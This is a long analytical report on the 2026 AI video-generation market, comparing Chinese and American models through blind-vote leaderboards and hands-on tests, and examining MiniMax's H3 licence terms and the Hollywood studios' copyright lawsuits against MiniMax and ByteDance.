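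### The gap Sora left

Caixin's claim that Sora 2 left a "lucrative void" in China's domestic market is hard to accept literally. OpenAI doesn't officially serve mainland China, so Sora 2 had no authorised market there to leave. Some Chinese studios may have reached it through resellers or VPNs, but Caixin gives no figure for such use. "Lucrative" also seems the wrong word for the app's business, given how much it cost to run.

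The remark makes more sense if it describes demand outside China, or Chinese producers who make videos for foreign audiences through overseas offices. ByteDance says the overseas share of calls to Seedance 2.0 was rising in the months when the Sora app closed, so the timing fits.

ByteDance's expansion is at least as good an explanation, though. That same spring, it added Seedance 2.0 to CapCut for paying users in Southeast Asia, Latin America, Africa, Japan, the United States and elsewhere. CapCut reportedly has 736 million monthly users on mobile, so even if all 500,000 people who still used Sora had switched to Seedance, ByteDance might hardly have noticed. Sora's API customers could have mattered more, because one software company can generate clips for thousands of people, but OpenAI hasn't published how many there were or how much they spent.

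Sora's closure may also have helped Chinese companies indirectly. Foreign studios that had built their work around Sora had to choose a new supplier in 2026, when Seedance and Kling were both improving quickly. In June, The AI Map, a guide for developers replacing Sora, listed Kling alongside Google's Veo 3.1 and models from three American start-ups, Runway, Luma and Pika.

### Runway and Luma

Runway and Luma AI depend on video much more than Google or OpenAI do, so neither can easily treat it as a side project. Both were in talks over multi-billion-dollar funding rounds in August 2025, according to a column in The Information. Chinese models led the field "for now", according to the same column, and Runway's Gen 3 Alpha and Luma's Ray 1 ranked behind many of them. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since Runway had already released Gen-4. Still, investors were evidently willing to consider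 putting very large sums into companies whose ranked models trailed Chinese ones.

Both companies still sold access to developers in June 2026, Runway through its own API and Luma through the API for its Dream Machine service. Runway has also begun to offer a competitor's model. Google names Runway as a customer for Omni Flash, and Runway's chief creative officer, Jamie Umpherson, describes Omni as "another way for our users to move quickly between ideas". Runway subscribers can now use Google's model to generate or edit a clip, starting from a prompt, an image or a video.

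This is a sensible business, and Higgsfield does much the same with other companies' models, including ByteDance's. But some of Runway's customers may be paying for Google's models, so Runway's customer numbers are poor evidence of the quality of its own. Adobe has built Omni into its Firefly service, and the design company Figma offers it in a tool called Weave. Google therefore reaches professional editors through software they already use, while ByteDance owns its main editing software.

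### What was on sale in July and in December

| Company | 31 July 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Omni Flash, with clips of up to 10 seconds (a preview version for developers); Veo 3.1 | Omni 1.2 Flash, with clips of up to 15 seconds; Veo still listed in November |
| OpenAI | Sora 2, through the API only | No video model |
| Runway | Its own models | Its own models and Google's Omni |
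| Luma | Its own models | Its own models |

Google improved its range of video models over these four months, while OpenAI's disappeared. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* names Google and xAI, the American company Elon Musk founded, as rivals that "forged ahead" in video while OpenAI cut back. In December, a customer who wanted an American model could still choose between several suppliers, but Google had by far the most resources to supply one.

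The Information reported OpenAI's plan to revive Sora in October, about a month after the API was due to close. A new Sora would have to compete with models that can make 30-second clips, and OpenAI would be starting again after cancelling the training runs that might have kept it competitive.

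## What blind votes and side-by-side tests show

Blind votes are the most direct evidence of whether Chinese companies make better video models than Google, the main American competitor left after OpenAI's exit. The two best-known rankings come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and Arena, a voting site that began as a UC Berkeley project called Chatbot Arena, according to Contrary Research.

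### How votes become ratings

On both sites, two models each make a clip from the same prompt. A voter watches both clips without seeing the models' names and picks one, so a company's reputation can't influence the vote.

Arena is open to the public, but Artificial Analysis now counts only votes from evaluators it has screened, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. About one comparison in five is a check with an answer almost everyone agrees on. If an evaluator fails these checks, the firm discards all their votes from that session. Each clip must play for at least eight seconds before the evaluator can vote.

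Both sites turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system first used for chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose model A has a rating of 1130 and model B has 1100. The exponent is −30/400, or −0.075, and 10 to that power is about 0.841, so the probability that a voter prefers A is 1/1.841, or about 54.3%. A 30-point lead is small, and most viewers would need many clips to notice it. Voters would prefer A about 64% of the time if it led by 100 points, and 76% if it led by 200.

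Artificial Analysis fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, rather than updating ratings after each game as in chess. The model finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If H3 usually beats Kling and Kling usually beats Vidu, those votes help to place H3 relative to Vidu, even if the two have rarely been compared directly.

Artificial Analysis fixes one model's rating at 1000 and rates the others relative to it, so only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Between August and October, it changed the fixed model from Seedance 1.5 pro to Kling 3.0 Pro. H3's rating for image-to-video with sound went from 1184 to 1140 over that period, but its lead over Kling 3.0 Pro grew from 112 points to 140.

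Every rating also has a margin of error. With 1,000 votes, the 54.3% in the example could be off by about three percentage points either way, so A's true lead could be from 8 to 52 points. With 4,000 votes, the range would narrow to roughly 19 to 41 points. Artificial Analysis publishes 95% confidence intervals but warns that they may be slightly too narrow, because they treat each vote as independent, and votes by the same person or on the same prompt may tend to go the same way.

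### What can sway a vote

Sound can change the ranking. On 16 June, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1211 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Without sound, HappyHorse led by 84 points, enough for voters to prefer it 62% of the time. Seedance's sound presumably made up for a weaker picture, although the silent ranking also used different prompts. Artificial Analysis now adjusts every clip to the same loudness so that no model can win by being louder.

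Resolution matters less in these blind votes than the companies' advertising suggests. Artificial Analysis shows clips at 1080p at most and shrinks anything larger before the vote, so a model gains little from 2K or 4K output. Its October ranking of H3 used 768p clips. It doesn't enlarge smaller clips, so models limited to 720p are at some disadvantage.

Two of the main improvements in Seedance 2.5, longer clips and support for large sets of references, can't directly raise its rating. The standard clip lasts 10 seconds, so voters never see whether the model can keep a character's face consistent for 30 seconds. Large sets of references aren't tested either, because text-to-video uses only words and image-to-video adds a single opening frame.

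The choice of prompts also affects the rankings, though less obviously. Artificial Analysis samples evenly across ten uses, from advertising to architecture, and ten capabilities, including physics, lettering and lip sync. This is a sensible way to rank general-purpose models, but performance on apartment flythroughs matters little to a maker of micro-dramas. The firm also deliberately favours difficult prompts with large movements and several interacting subjects, which ByteDance admits are among Seedance 2.5's weaknesses. Category rankings, which use only the votes for one use or capability, are a better guide for a customer with a particular job.

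The ratings may also overstate the quality of the downloadable version of H3. Artificial Analysis turns on prompt rewriting when a model's maker recommends it, and MiniMax calls its hosted rewriting module critical to quality. Someone who runs H3 at home with a plain one-line prompt is unlikely to get the same results.

### The standings when the models came out

On 3 August, three days after launch, 凤凰网 carried a report that H3 ranked first in video editing with sound on Artificial Analysis, with a score of 1130. It was ahead of Google's Gemini Omni Flash and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 and Wan 2.7.

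H3 did not lead in the other two tasks. In August, Omni Flash ranked first in text-to-video, and H3 was among the nine Chinese models behind it. For image-to-video, the best record from that month is a 24 August copy of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which also lists the leaders without sound.

| Image-to-video, 24 August | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
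| Seedance 2.0 | 1191 (first) | 1337 (third) |
| H3 | 1184 (second) | 1346 (second) |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 1182 (third) | 1365 (first) |

With sound, the three models were almost level. Seedance 2.0 led H3 by seven points, which means voters would prefer it 51% of the time, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Without sound, Omni Flash had a somewhat clearer lead over Seedance 2.0 of 28 points, which means voters would prefer it 54% of the time.

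These results were very good for a start-up with far less money than ByteDance or Google. The best model depended on the task, since a different company led each of these two versions of image-to-video and H3 led editing.

Google's position had improved a great deal since June. In the 16 June ranking of text-to-video models with sound, its best model was Veo 3.1, whose score of 1094 was 117 points behind Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0. At that gap, voters would have preferred either Chinese model to Veo about two times in three. China's lead was that large partly because Artificial Analysis hadn't yet ranked Omni Flash, which had come out in May.

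Seedance 2.5 was missing from the August rankings too. Artificial Analysis tests models through interfaces that are public or soon will be, and ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 without a public API. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*, written soon after the release of the previous version, Seedance 2.0, noted that rankings did not yet fully cover that model and argued that Chinese companies were releasing models faster than independent benchmarks could cover them.

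Artificial Analysis added Seedance 2.5 to its ranking for image-to-video with sound sometime between late September and 26 October, two to three months after the launch. Any claim in August that the site's blind votes had put Seedance 2.5 ahead of Google was therefore premature.

### Counting the Chinese models

Two counts of Chinese models near the top circulate widely, and they come from rankings a year apart.

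The older one is from a 7 August 2025 column in The Information, which wrote that Chinese companies' models "hold 14 out of the top 20 spots" in text-to-video on Artificial Analysis. The column predates both H3 and Seedance 2.5.

The newer count, nine out of ten, dates from August 2026 and is associated with a Bloomberg Opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke. The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video*, which discusses the column, states that "Nine of the world's top 10 text-to-video models are now Chinese." The exception, the American model Omni Flash, ranked first, which is hard to reconcile with the headline's claim that China "won".

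The two figures are consistent. In 2025, Google held second, fourth and sixth place and OpenAI held tenth, so at most six of the top ten models were Chinese. At least eight of the next ten must have been Chinese to bring the total to 14. Chinese companies had many good models in 2025, but a large share ranked in the lower half of the list. By August 2026, Chinese companies had moved up and held almost all of the top ten places.

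The nine Chinese models in the top ten came from five companies. Alibaba had four, two versions each of Wan and HappyHorse. Kuaishou had two versions of Kling, and MiniMax, ByteDance and Skywork had one model each. The remaining model came from an American company. This is still a strong result for China, but a company can add to its count by releasing a cheaper variant of the same model.

Other Artificial Analysis rankings give different counts.

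| Date | Task | Chinese entries | In first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Text-to-video | 14 of the top 20 | ByteDance |
| 16 June 2026 | Text-to-video with sound | 7 of the top 10 | Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0, level |
| August 2026 | Text-to-video | 9 of the top 10 | Gemini Omni Flash |
| 24 August 2026 | Image-to-video with sound | 7 of the top 10 | Seedance 2.0 |
| 26 October 2026 | Image-to-video with sound | 6 of the top 10 | H3, in a near tie |

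The highest count coincides with an American model in first place, and the lowest with a Chinese model in first place. A count of entries measures how many good models a country's companies have released, but a customer who wants the best clip needs to know which model is first and by how much.

In August 2026, 13 of the top 20 entries for image-to-video with sound were Chinese, compared with 14 a year earlier for a different task. Four of the 13 were versions of Kling 3.0, all ranked between 13th and 19th. Kuaishou, which makes Kling, had slipped to these ranks before it released Kling 4.0. Voters preferred Seedance 2.0 to Kuaishou's best-ranked model about two-thirds of the time.

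### From October to December

Seedance 2.5 appears in the 26 October copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which ranks models on image-to-video with sound. The ranking also lists the price per minute of video through each maker's API.

| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H3 (768p) | 1140 | 1124–1156 | $4.80 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1138 | 1123–1153 | $2.55 |
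| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1138 | 1121–1155 | $34.12 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1132 | 1115–1149 | $9.12 |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1127 | 1111–1143 | $12.00 |
| 6 | H3 Max | 1125 | 1108–1142 | $5.76 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1121 | 1103–1139 | $22.45 |

H3's two-point lead over Seedance 2.5 is too small to matter, since it predicts that voters would prefer H3 only 50.3% of the time. Artificial Analysis estimates that any of the first six models could be the best. One of the six is American, and FLUX 3 Max comes from Black Forest Labs, a German company. H3 Max is harder to assign to a country, because the American company fal.ai made it by further training MiniMax's open weights. The eighth model is 35 points behind the seventh.

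Although the two models are nearly tied in the ratings, a minute of Seedance 2.5 costs about seven times as much as a minute of H3. Part of the difference is for higher resolution, since the H3 price is for 768p and the site uses 1080p prices where a model offers it. Customers may also be paying for longer clips and more references, neither of which affects the rating. Someone who only wants to animate a photograph for ten seconds gets very little for the extra $29 a minute.

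Seedance 2.5 was also only 17 points above Seedance 2.0, so voters would prefer the new version 52% of the time. The gap probably understates the upgrade, given what the test leaves out, but it does suggest that ByteDance improved short clips only slightly.

Without sound, Google kept the lead it had held in August. Omni Flash was at 1368, 12 points ahead of H3.

Arena's public voters rated the Chinese models less favourably in November. Google's Omni 1.2 Flash reached the top of both of Arena's main video rankings on 5 November, according to 魏琳华's *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (2026), a comparative test on DoNews. For the week of 9 to 15 November, IT之家 reported that Seedance 2.0 was sixth in video, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth. Its headline puts Chinese models in the top five, but its summary lists none above sixth.

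Positions on Arena change quickly. Wan 3.0 debuted in the top three in the week of 31 August, as IT之家 reported at the time, but was eighth ten weeks later. Arena and Artificial Analysis can also rank the same models differently. In the spring, Seedance 2.0 led HappyHorse-1.0 on Arena in text-to-video and image-to-video, while HappyHorse led in three of the four categories on Artificial Analysis, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The Arena gaps were only 16 and 10 points, and Arena still labelled the results preliminary.

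H3 probably stayed near the top of Artificial Analysis into November. It had been the highest-rated model with open weights in October, and gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) describes a ranking, compiled from Artificial Analysis scores, with at least one such model in the top three.

By 3 December, Artificial Analysis had replaced its text-to-video and image-to-video rankings with new versions that use different sets of prompts, so ratings from October can't be compared directly with the new ones. The most recent evidence favours Google on Arena. On Artificial Analysis, Google is level with the best Chinese models or slightly ahead, depending on whether the clips have sound.

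### H3 against Seedance 2.5, task by task

A rating averages over hundreds of prompts, so two models can have the same score but different faults. The Chinese technology outlet Silicon Star (硅星人) found different faults in H3 and Seedance 2.5 when it gave them the same three tasks on launch day. Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished the results on 1 August.

The prompt for the museum film describes a fox that enters a natural history museum at midnight and meets a waking *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton. It specifies a continuous 15-second take with five camera movements. The camera must dive through the ribs of a hanging whale skeleton, follow the running fox from the side at a height of 20 centimetres, whip round to the dinosaur's skull, circle 270 degrees around both animals, and pull back and up to show the whole hall.

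H3 produced a convincing single take. The fox, the skeleton and the display cases stayed where they should, and the reflections on the floor mostly matched. But H3 left out the dive through the whale, followed the fox from behind and never really made it run. The whale at the end was a complete animal instead of a skeleton.

Seedance 2.5 followed most of the camera instructions that H3 had missed, and its fox ran properly. However, it produced several shots instead of the single take requested, and they did not seem to show the same museum. The stone columns disappeared in the final view, and several skeletons turned into living animals.

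In the advertisement test, a dancer printed on a drink can had to step out of it, perform and return to the packaging. H3's version looked more like a finished commercial. It preserved most of the product design, matched the sounds of the can opening and the drums to the picture, and displayed the closing slogan correctly. But the moonwalk was unclear, the blue ripples under the dancer's feet were missing, and the dancer briefly appeared both on the can and in front of it. The last shot also moved towards the left can instead of the right one specified in the prompt.

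Seedance 2.5 lit the scene less attractively than H3 and turned the moonwalk into a few small running steps. But it handled the change from a flat picture to a solid dancer better and ended on the correct can. Silicon Star thought H3's clip looked more like an advertisement at first sight, but Seedance's followed the storyboard more accurately.

The last prompt asked for a two-by-two grid of synchronised views of a two-armed robot, one from its head, one from each wrist and one from directly above the table. The right gripper had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the left gripper, which had to put it on a green tray. The timing of each event could differ by no more than two frames between views.

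Both models failed. H3 showed the same viewpoint four times. Seedance 2.5 produced different viewpoints, but the robot and its movements had little to do with the prompt. This task is much harder than the others because the cube's position has to be consistent across four camera views. Seedance 2.5's failure is further reason to doubt that it is ready to supply robot training data.

Silicon Star concluded that H3 is better at getting the look of a film right, and Seedance 2.5 at following the director's instructions. That is plausible from the first two tasks, but two clips per model are weak evidence of a general difference. Another run with the same prompts might have produced different mistakes. The testers also knew which model had made each clip.

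The set-ups were also unequal. Silicon Star used Seedance 2.5 through Xiaoyunque (小云雀), a ByteDance video-making agent that offered 720p output, and ran H3 through a different service with different specifications. Silicon Star warned against attributing differences in sharpness to the models. The agent may matter more than the resolution, because such systems can rewrite a prompt or plan a sequence of shots before calling the video model. If Xiaoyunque split the museum scene into shots, that would explain why the clip followed each camera instruction but was not a single take, and the agent rather than Seedance 2.5 would be responsible.

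### Other trials

魏琳华's test in November compared Seedance 2.5 with three newer models (Kling 4.0, Wan 3.0 and a preview of Vidu Q4). It didn't include H3 or any Google model. Seedance 2.5 did best on a man's rapid changes of emotion, a dance with nine specified moves, and a flame whose light had to sweep across a face. It also generated the most convincing slap in an office fight scene.

Seedance 2.5 did worse when it had to combine references. In a fruit-stall scene based on six reference images, it left out a motor scooter and turned a U-shaped magnet into a round one. Wan 3.0 reproduced the magnet, the scales and the striped umbrella correctly. Kling 4.0 was best at simulating a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls in which a blow at one end knocks out the ball at the other. The balls moved too slowly in Seedance's video and flew about at random in Vidu's and Wan's. No model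 was best in every test, but Seedance 2.5 was still a strong choice more than three months after its launch.

Professional users seem to agree. Silicon Star's *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that nearly every app offering several video models still gave Seedance the most prominent place and sent it the complex jobs. It also says that potential customers told MiniMax in mid-July that H3 would struggle to compete if it were only available through a paid API, partly because its results still fell short of Seedance's. Those customers were comparing H3 with Seedance 2.0, which voters rated almost the same as H3 a month later. The customers may have been judging harder tasks than a ten-second clip, or may have preferred a product their teams already knew.

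### Benchmarks with fixed scores

SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark for AI models, scores each model on a fixed set of tasks. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reports SuperCLUE's image-to-video results of 23 October. Each model's total is the average of two scores, one for basic abilities and one for practical applications.

| Model | Total score |
|---|---|
| H3 | 71.46 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 67.38 |
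| Wan 3.0 | 66.63 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 65.79 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 64.63 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 64.06 |

SuperCLUE includes foreign models for comparison but leaves them out of its official ranking. H3 leads because of its score in practical applications, which was 75.82. Wan 3.0 was slightly better at the basics.

Seedance 2.5's low score is a misleading measure of picture quality. SuperCLUE gives zero for any task a model can't complete, including those blocked by content filters or limits on showing real people, and it lists Seedance 2.5 and Omni 1.1 Flash among the models affected. If Seedance 2.5 failed to complete a little under 10% of the tasks, and would have done as well on those as on the rest, it would have matched H3's score without the zeros. The number of zeros isn't public, so this shows only that a fairly modest refusal rate could explain the whole gap. Artificial Analysis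 leaves refused prompts out of its video editing ranking. Scoring refusals as zero makes sense for a customer who needs the clip regardless of why the model refused, but leaving them out gives a better idea of what the model can do.

Most academic benchmarks do not yet cover the July models. *China Pulls Ahead in AI Video Race* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing that eight of the top ten models on VBench-2.0 were Chinese. VBench-2.0 automatically scores clips on qualities such as physical plausibility. The article came out on 1 June, so the eight cannot include H3 or Seedance 2.5.

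*VABench* (2026), which evaluates sound and picture together, also covers an earlier generation of models. Google's Veo 3 produced the clearest speech from text prompts, scoring 2.55, followed by Alibaba's Wan 2.5 at 2.40 and OpenAI's Sora 2 at 2.37. On artistry, Kling and Wan 2.5 scored slightly higher than both American models from text prompts, but Veo 3 came first when the models started from an image. The differences among the leaders were small on both measures.

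## Copyright disputes and where the models may be used

MiniMax sells access to H3 worldwide through its API, but its licence for the downloadable model excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. People and companies there need separate permission to run H3 on their own machines. MiniMax blames a lawsuit by Hollywood studios for the American exclusion and unsettled rules on generated video for the other three. ByteDance also clashed with the studios over Seedance 2.0 but later released that model to American users.

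### H3's Community License

Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* goes through the Community License clause by clause, as it stood on 5 August. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to H3, so it has a reason to stress the risks of running the model locally, but it quotes the main clauses by number, so readers can easily check its interpretation.

The territorial limit covers clips as well as the model, since licensees may not use, share or display H3 "or any of their Outputs or results" outside the permitted territory. An agency in Singapore could therefore run H3 on its own computers and show the resulting advertisement in Singapore, but not in Berlin. Similarly, a Chinese micro-drama studio could not sell episodes it made locally with H3 to American viewers. Read literally, the clause would also cover a sample clip that a researcher in Beijing posts on a website accessible worldwide.

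A company whose commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year needs prior written authorisation from MiniMax. Any company that builds H3 into a commercial product or service must also display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently in its user interface. Atlas Cloud takes this to mean that the name must appear in the app or website, not in every finished film. The licence encourages a "Powered by MiniMax H3" credit and a label identifying the video as AI-generated, but doesn't require either.

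Other duties fall mainly on companies that offer H3 to the public. They must bind their own users to the licence's restrictions, test safeguards against abuse, provide a way to report problems, and suspend repeat offenders. Nobody may use H3 or its clips to improve another AI model.

Users own what they make with the downloaded model, but they are responsible for it. If someone sues MiniMax because of a user's clips, the user has to defend the company and cover its losses. But MiniMax promises to defend API customers against patent and copyright claims, up to a limit, as long as they report the claim promptly and let MiniMax control the defence. The promise excludes claims that arise from the customer's own data, so it probably wouldn't help someone who uploaded a picture of Spider-Man as a reference.

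It doesn't cover trademarks either. Atlas Cloud points to one of MiniMax's own H3 demonstrations, whose prompt named a sportswear website as a style reference and included a photograph of a shoe. The prompt didn't ask for a logo, but the video shows a legible Nike swoosh and product name. H3 may have copied the logo from the photograph, but an advertiser would still need to remove the logo.

| | H3 through MiniMax's API | Downloaded H3 |
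|---|---|---|
| Excluded territories | None | EU, UK, South Korea and US, without a separate licence |
| Company revenue | No limit | Written authorisation needed above $20 million a year |
| Display of the model's name | Not required | Required in commercial products and services |
| Copyright claims over a clip | MiniMax defends the customer, with conditions | The user is responsible and must protect MiniMax |

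Smaller companies may be unsure whether they can use the downloaded model commercially for free. In its help page *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, tells anyone doing commercial work with a local copy of H3 to buy a licence. That conflicts with the $20 million threshold Atlas Cloud describes. Comfy is the only official reseller of these licences, so it benefits from a strict reading. MiniMax could also have changed the terms between 5 August and 1 September, when Comfy last updated the page. A small studio should check the current licence before paying.

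### Why MiniMax excluded four markets

MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes the exclusion of the United States to "ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios". For the EU, the UK and South Korea, it cites changing rules on likenesses, copyright, safety and AI-generated content. MiniMax says it could have waited until the rules were clear everywhere, but chose to release the weights with limits that it might later lift. It describes the exclusions as "not yet" and promises to announce any changes openly.

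The API remains available in all four territories because MiniMax runs the computers behind it and can filter what customers make. The company can't control what someone does with a downloaded copy. In the discussion below the Q&A, for example, the creator of an "uncensored" version of another video model asked about making one of H3 and hosting it on a website.

This distinction is reasonable but explains only part of the policy, because MiniMax loses the same control when someone in Brazil or Japan downloads H3, and it allows that. The four exclusions make more sense if MiniMax chose the places where it thought misuse or copyright claims would cost it most.

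Organisations in an excluded territory can apply for a licence through an online form. MiniMax says it will review how they plan to use H3 and check that they have suitable safeguards. But a MiniMax representative told one developer that "apply will auto get access". If approval is automatic, MiniMax gets a record of who has promised to follow the rules but does little to check whether they can. Comfy says its commercial licences are "available globally" but does not mention the excluded territories.

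Developers objected that MiniMax had promoted H3 as an open-weight model without making the restrictions clear before release. One argued that the weights weren't meaningfully open if many of the developers promised them couldn't legally use them. That criticism is fair, because someone in France can inspect the files but can't rely on the ordinary licence to run the model or publish its clips.

Others raised practical problems. One asked whether researchers in excluded territories needed a formal licence just to post their results, and why the application form was on Feishu, a Chinese workplace platform. MiniMax replied that it would move the form to its own domain but didn't say whether researchers needed a licence. Another developer noticed that the form required a company name, which left hobbyists unsure how to apply.

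One commenter also pointed out that people in these countries can still download H3, and predicted that only companies would comply, to avoid the risk. That seems likely, because an anonymous hobbyist has little reason to expect a lawsuit over a few private clips, while an advertising agency's clients have lawyers who will read the licence.

Comfy describes a similar community licence for MiniMax's Music 3 model, with free commercial use below $20 million in annual revenue and duties to credit the model and provide safeguards. Comfy's description mentions no excluded territories. If Music 3 really has none, general uncertainty about AI rules can't fully explain H3's territorial limits, since the EU's labelling rules cover generated audio as well as video. The Hollywood lawsuit, which concerns films and their characters, would then seem the more important reason.

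### The studios' case against MiniMax

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued through 12 of their companies in a federal court in California on 16 September 2025, ten and a half months before H3 came out. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) names three defendants: MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind it, and Nanonoble, a Singapore company that is listed as the developer of the Hailuo AI app. Nanonoble also licenses H3's weights to developers.

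The studios' main claim is direct infringement. They allege that MiniMax copied their films and programmes to train its models, then copied their characters again whenever Hailuo produced a clip of them. According to the complaint, a simple request for Darth Vader, Wonder Woman or the Minions was enough to get such a clip. As a fallback, the studios claim that MiniMax is responsible for encouraging infringement if the court decides that Hailuo's users are the ones who infringe.

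Much of the studios' evidence comes from MiniMax's own marketing. The company's Instagram and WeChat accounts promoted Hailuo with pictures and videos of the studios' characters, including a Minions video that received more than 18,600 likes. Hailuo's "Explore" page showed users' clips of famous characters alongside the prompts that produced them. The studios' lawyers sent MiniMax a list of infringed characters on 27 August 2025 and say they got no substantive response.

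The studios also argue in their complaint that MiniMax could have prevented this. Hailuo already blocked violence and nudity, and by default it rewrote users' prompts before generating anything, so MiniMax had places to add a copyright filter. When MiniMax later explained H3's licence, it said it can enforce copyright measures on its API. It may not have had the same tools in 2025, but the statement helps the studios because it makes it harder for MiniMax to argue that filtering is impractical.

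The studios want damages and MiniMax's profits. They can instead choose statutory damages, which the court sets within legal limits, up to $150,000 for each work infringed wilfully. The limit applies to each work, however many clips copy it, so the maximum for 500 works would be $75 million. The studios also want an order stopping MiniMax from offering Hailuo "without appropriate copyright protections", according to Claims Journal's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros Discovery Sue MiniMax for Copyright Infringement* (2025). Such an order could matter more than the money because it could affect whether Americans can use MiniMax's video service.

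On 19 December, before MiniMax had to respond, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. threatened to dismiss the case because the studios hadn't shown that they had delivered the complaint to the defendants. The studios replied that specialists expected delivery in China and Singapore to take 8 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*.

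In April 2026, the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, calling it "entirely artificial", according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al*. *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains why the judge rejected all three of their arguments. The ruling came on 22 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

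The defendants first argued that an American court had no power over them. The judge disagreed because they had applied to register the MiniMax trademark for use in the United States, which was enough of a connection at this stage. Blocking American downloads of H3 therefore wouldn't remove MiniMax from the case.

They also argued that the studios hadn't shown they owned copyright in the characters separately from the films. But American copyright law can protect a character that is distinctive enough, and the complaint listed dozens of famous characters.

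The third argument was that neither training the model nor generating clips, as the studios described them, amounted to infringement. Nanonoble cited the Supreme Court's recent decision involving the internet provider Cox, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright cases. That decision limited when a service is liable for its customers' infringement. The judge found that MiniMax's advertising made this case different, because the studios had plausibly alleged that the company actively encouraged people to copy their characters. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement".

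At this stage, a judge asks only whether the studios would have a valid case if their factual claims were true, so the ruling doesn't mean that MiniMax broke the law. The studios still have to prove those claims, and MiniMax can still argue that its training was fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission.

Nanonoble responded in June with an unusual counterclaim. The studios' investigators had accepted Hailuo's terms of use before generating many of the example clips, and those terms require users to cover Nanonoble's losses if their use leads to a legal claim. If the argument works, the studios could win the lawsuit and then have to reimburse Nanonoble for the damages. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI’s Terms of Use in Disney’s Answer* (2026) argues that the counterclaim should be taken seriously, partly because the studios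 raised so many defences against it. The studios deny that the terms are enforceable in this case.

The counterclaim seems unlikely to defeat the whole lawsuit, because the studios' investigators were not involved in MiniMax's advertisements, the clips ordinary users posted, or training the models. It is still a warning to anyone who downloads H3, because the model's licence contains a similar promise to protect MiniMax from claims.

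The studios had answered the counterclaim by the end of June, and in August MiniMax said the litigation was ongoing. The case had apparently not gone to trial or been settled by early December. The court has yet to decide the central questions of whether MiniMax's training was legal and who is responsible for the clips.

The same studios are also suing Midjourney, an American image and video company. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure requiring Midjourney to copy the image and video data used to train five generations of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. MiniMax may face a similar procedure, which would give the studios much better evidence than clips of Darth Vader.

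Fair use could still defeat the training claims. Midjourney's *Defendant's Answer to Complaint* (2025) cites two June 2025 decisions that described AI training as highly or even "spectacularly" transformative, meaning it used the works for a very different purpose. Those decisions concerned language models trained on books. The studios' position is stronger in one respect, because they can show clips that closely resemble their characters, and a court could find some of those clips illegal even if it found the training legal.

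### Seedance 2.0 and its release abroad

ByteDance's dispute with Hollywood began shortly after it released Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. A generated clip showing likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt spread online. Six studios then demanded that ByteDance stop training on their copyrighted material and block users from generating clips based on it, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

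Users outside China could not get the model through CapCut until the spring. The dispute probably contributed to the delay, since ByteDance added safeguards to the CapCut version. A shortage of computing power may also have contributed, because Seedance customers still faced queues in April.

CapCut blocks reference images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters, and Seedance 2.0 puts an invisible watermark on its videos. These measures address only part of what the studios wanted. Users may still be able to generate a famous character by describing it in words, and a watermark helps identify a clip only after it has been made. The safeguards also do not address the demand about training.

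The CapCut release included paying users in the United States and parts of Europe. It was unclear whether the same safeguards applied when customers used Seedance 2.0 through another company's API. The dispute was still unresolved at that point.

ByteDance reached American consumers while the studios were still objecting, and MiniMax kept its API open to Americans while fighting the studios in court. Both companies evidently consider a hosted service in the United States worth the legal risk. MiniMax was more cautious only about releasing its model weights, and ByteDance doesn't release its weights at all.

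### Where people can use Seedance 2.5

Seedance 2.5 launched in China through Jimeng, Doubao Pro and Coze. Customers elsewhere can reach it through other companies, including Cloudflare, which is American, and the resellers described earlier. Atlas Cloud also advertises the model as live. It is less clear in which countries ByteDance offers Seedance 2.5 in its own apps. CapCut offers Seedance 2.0 in some regions, but 2.5 may not be available in the same ones.

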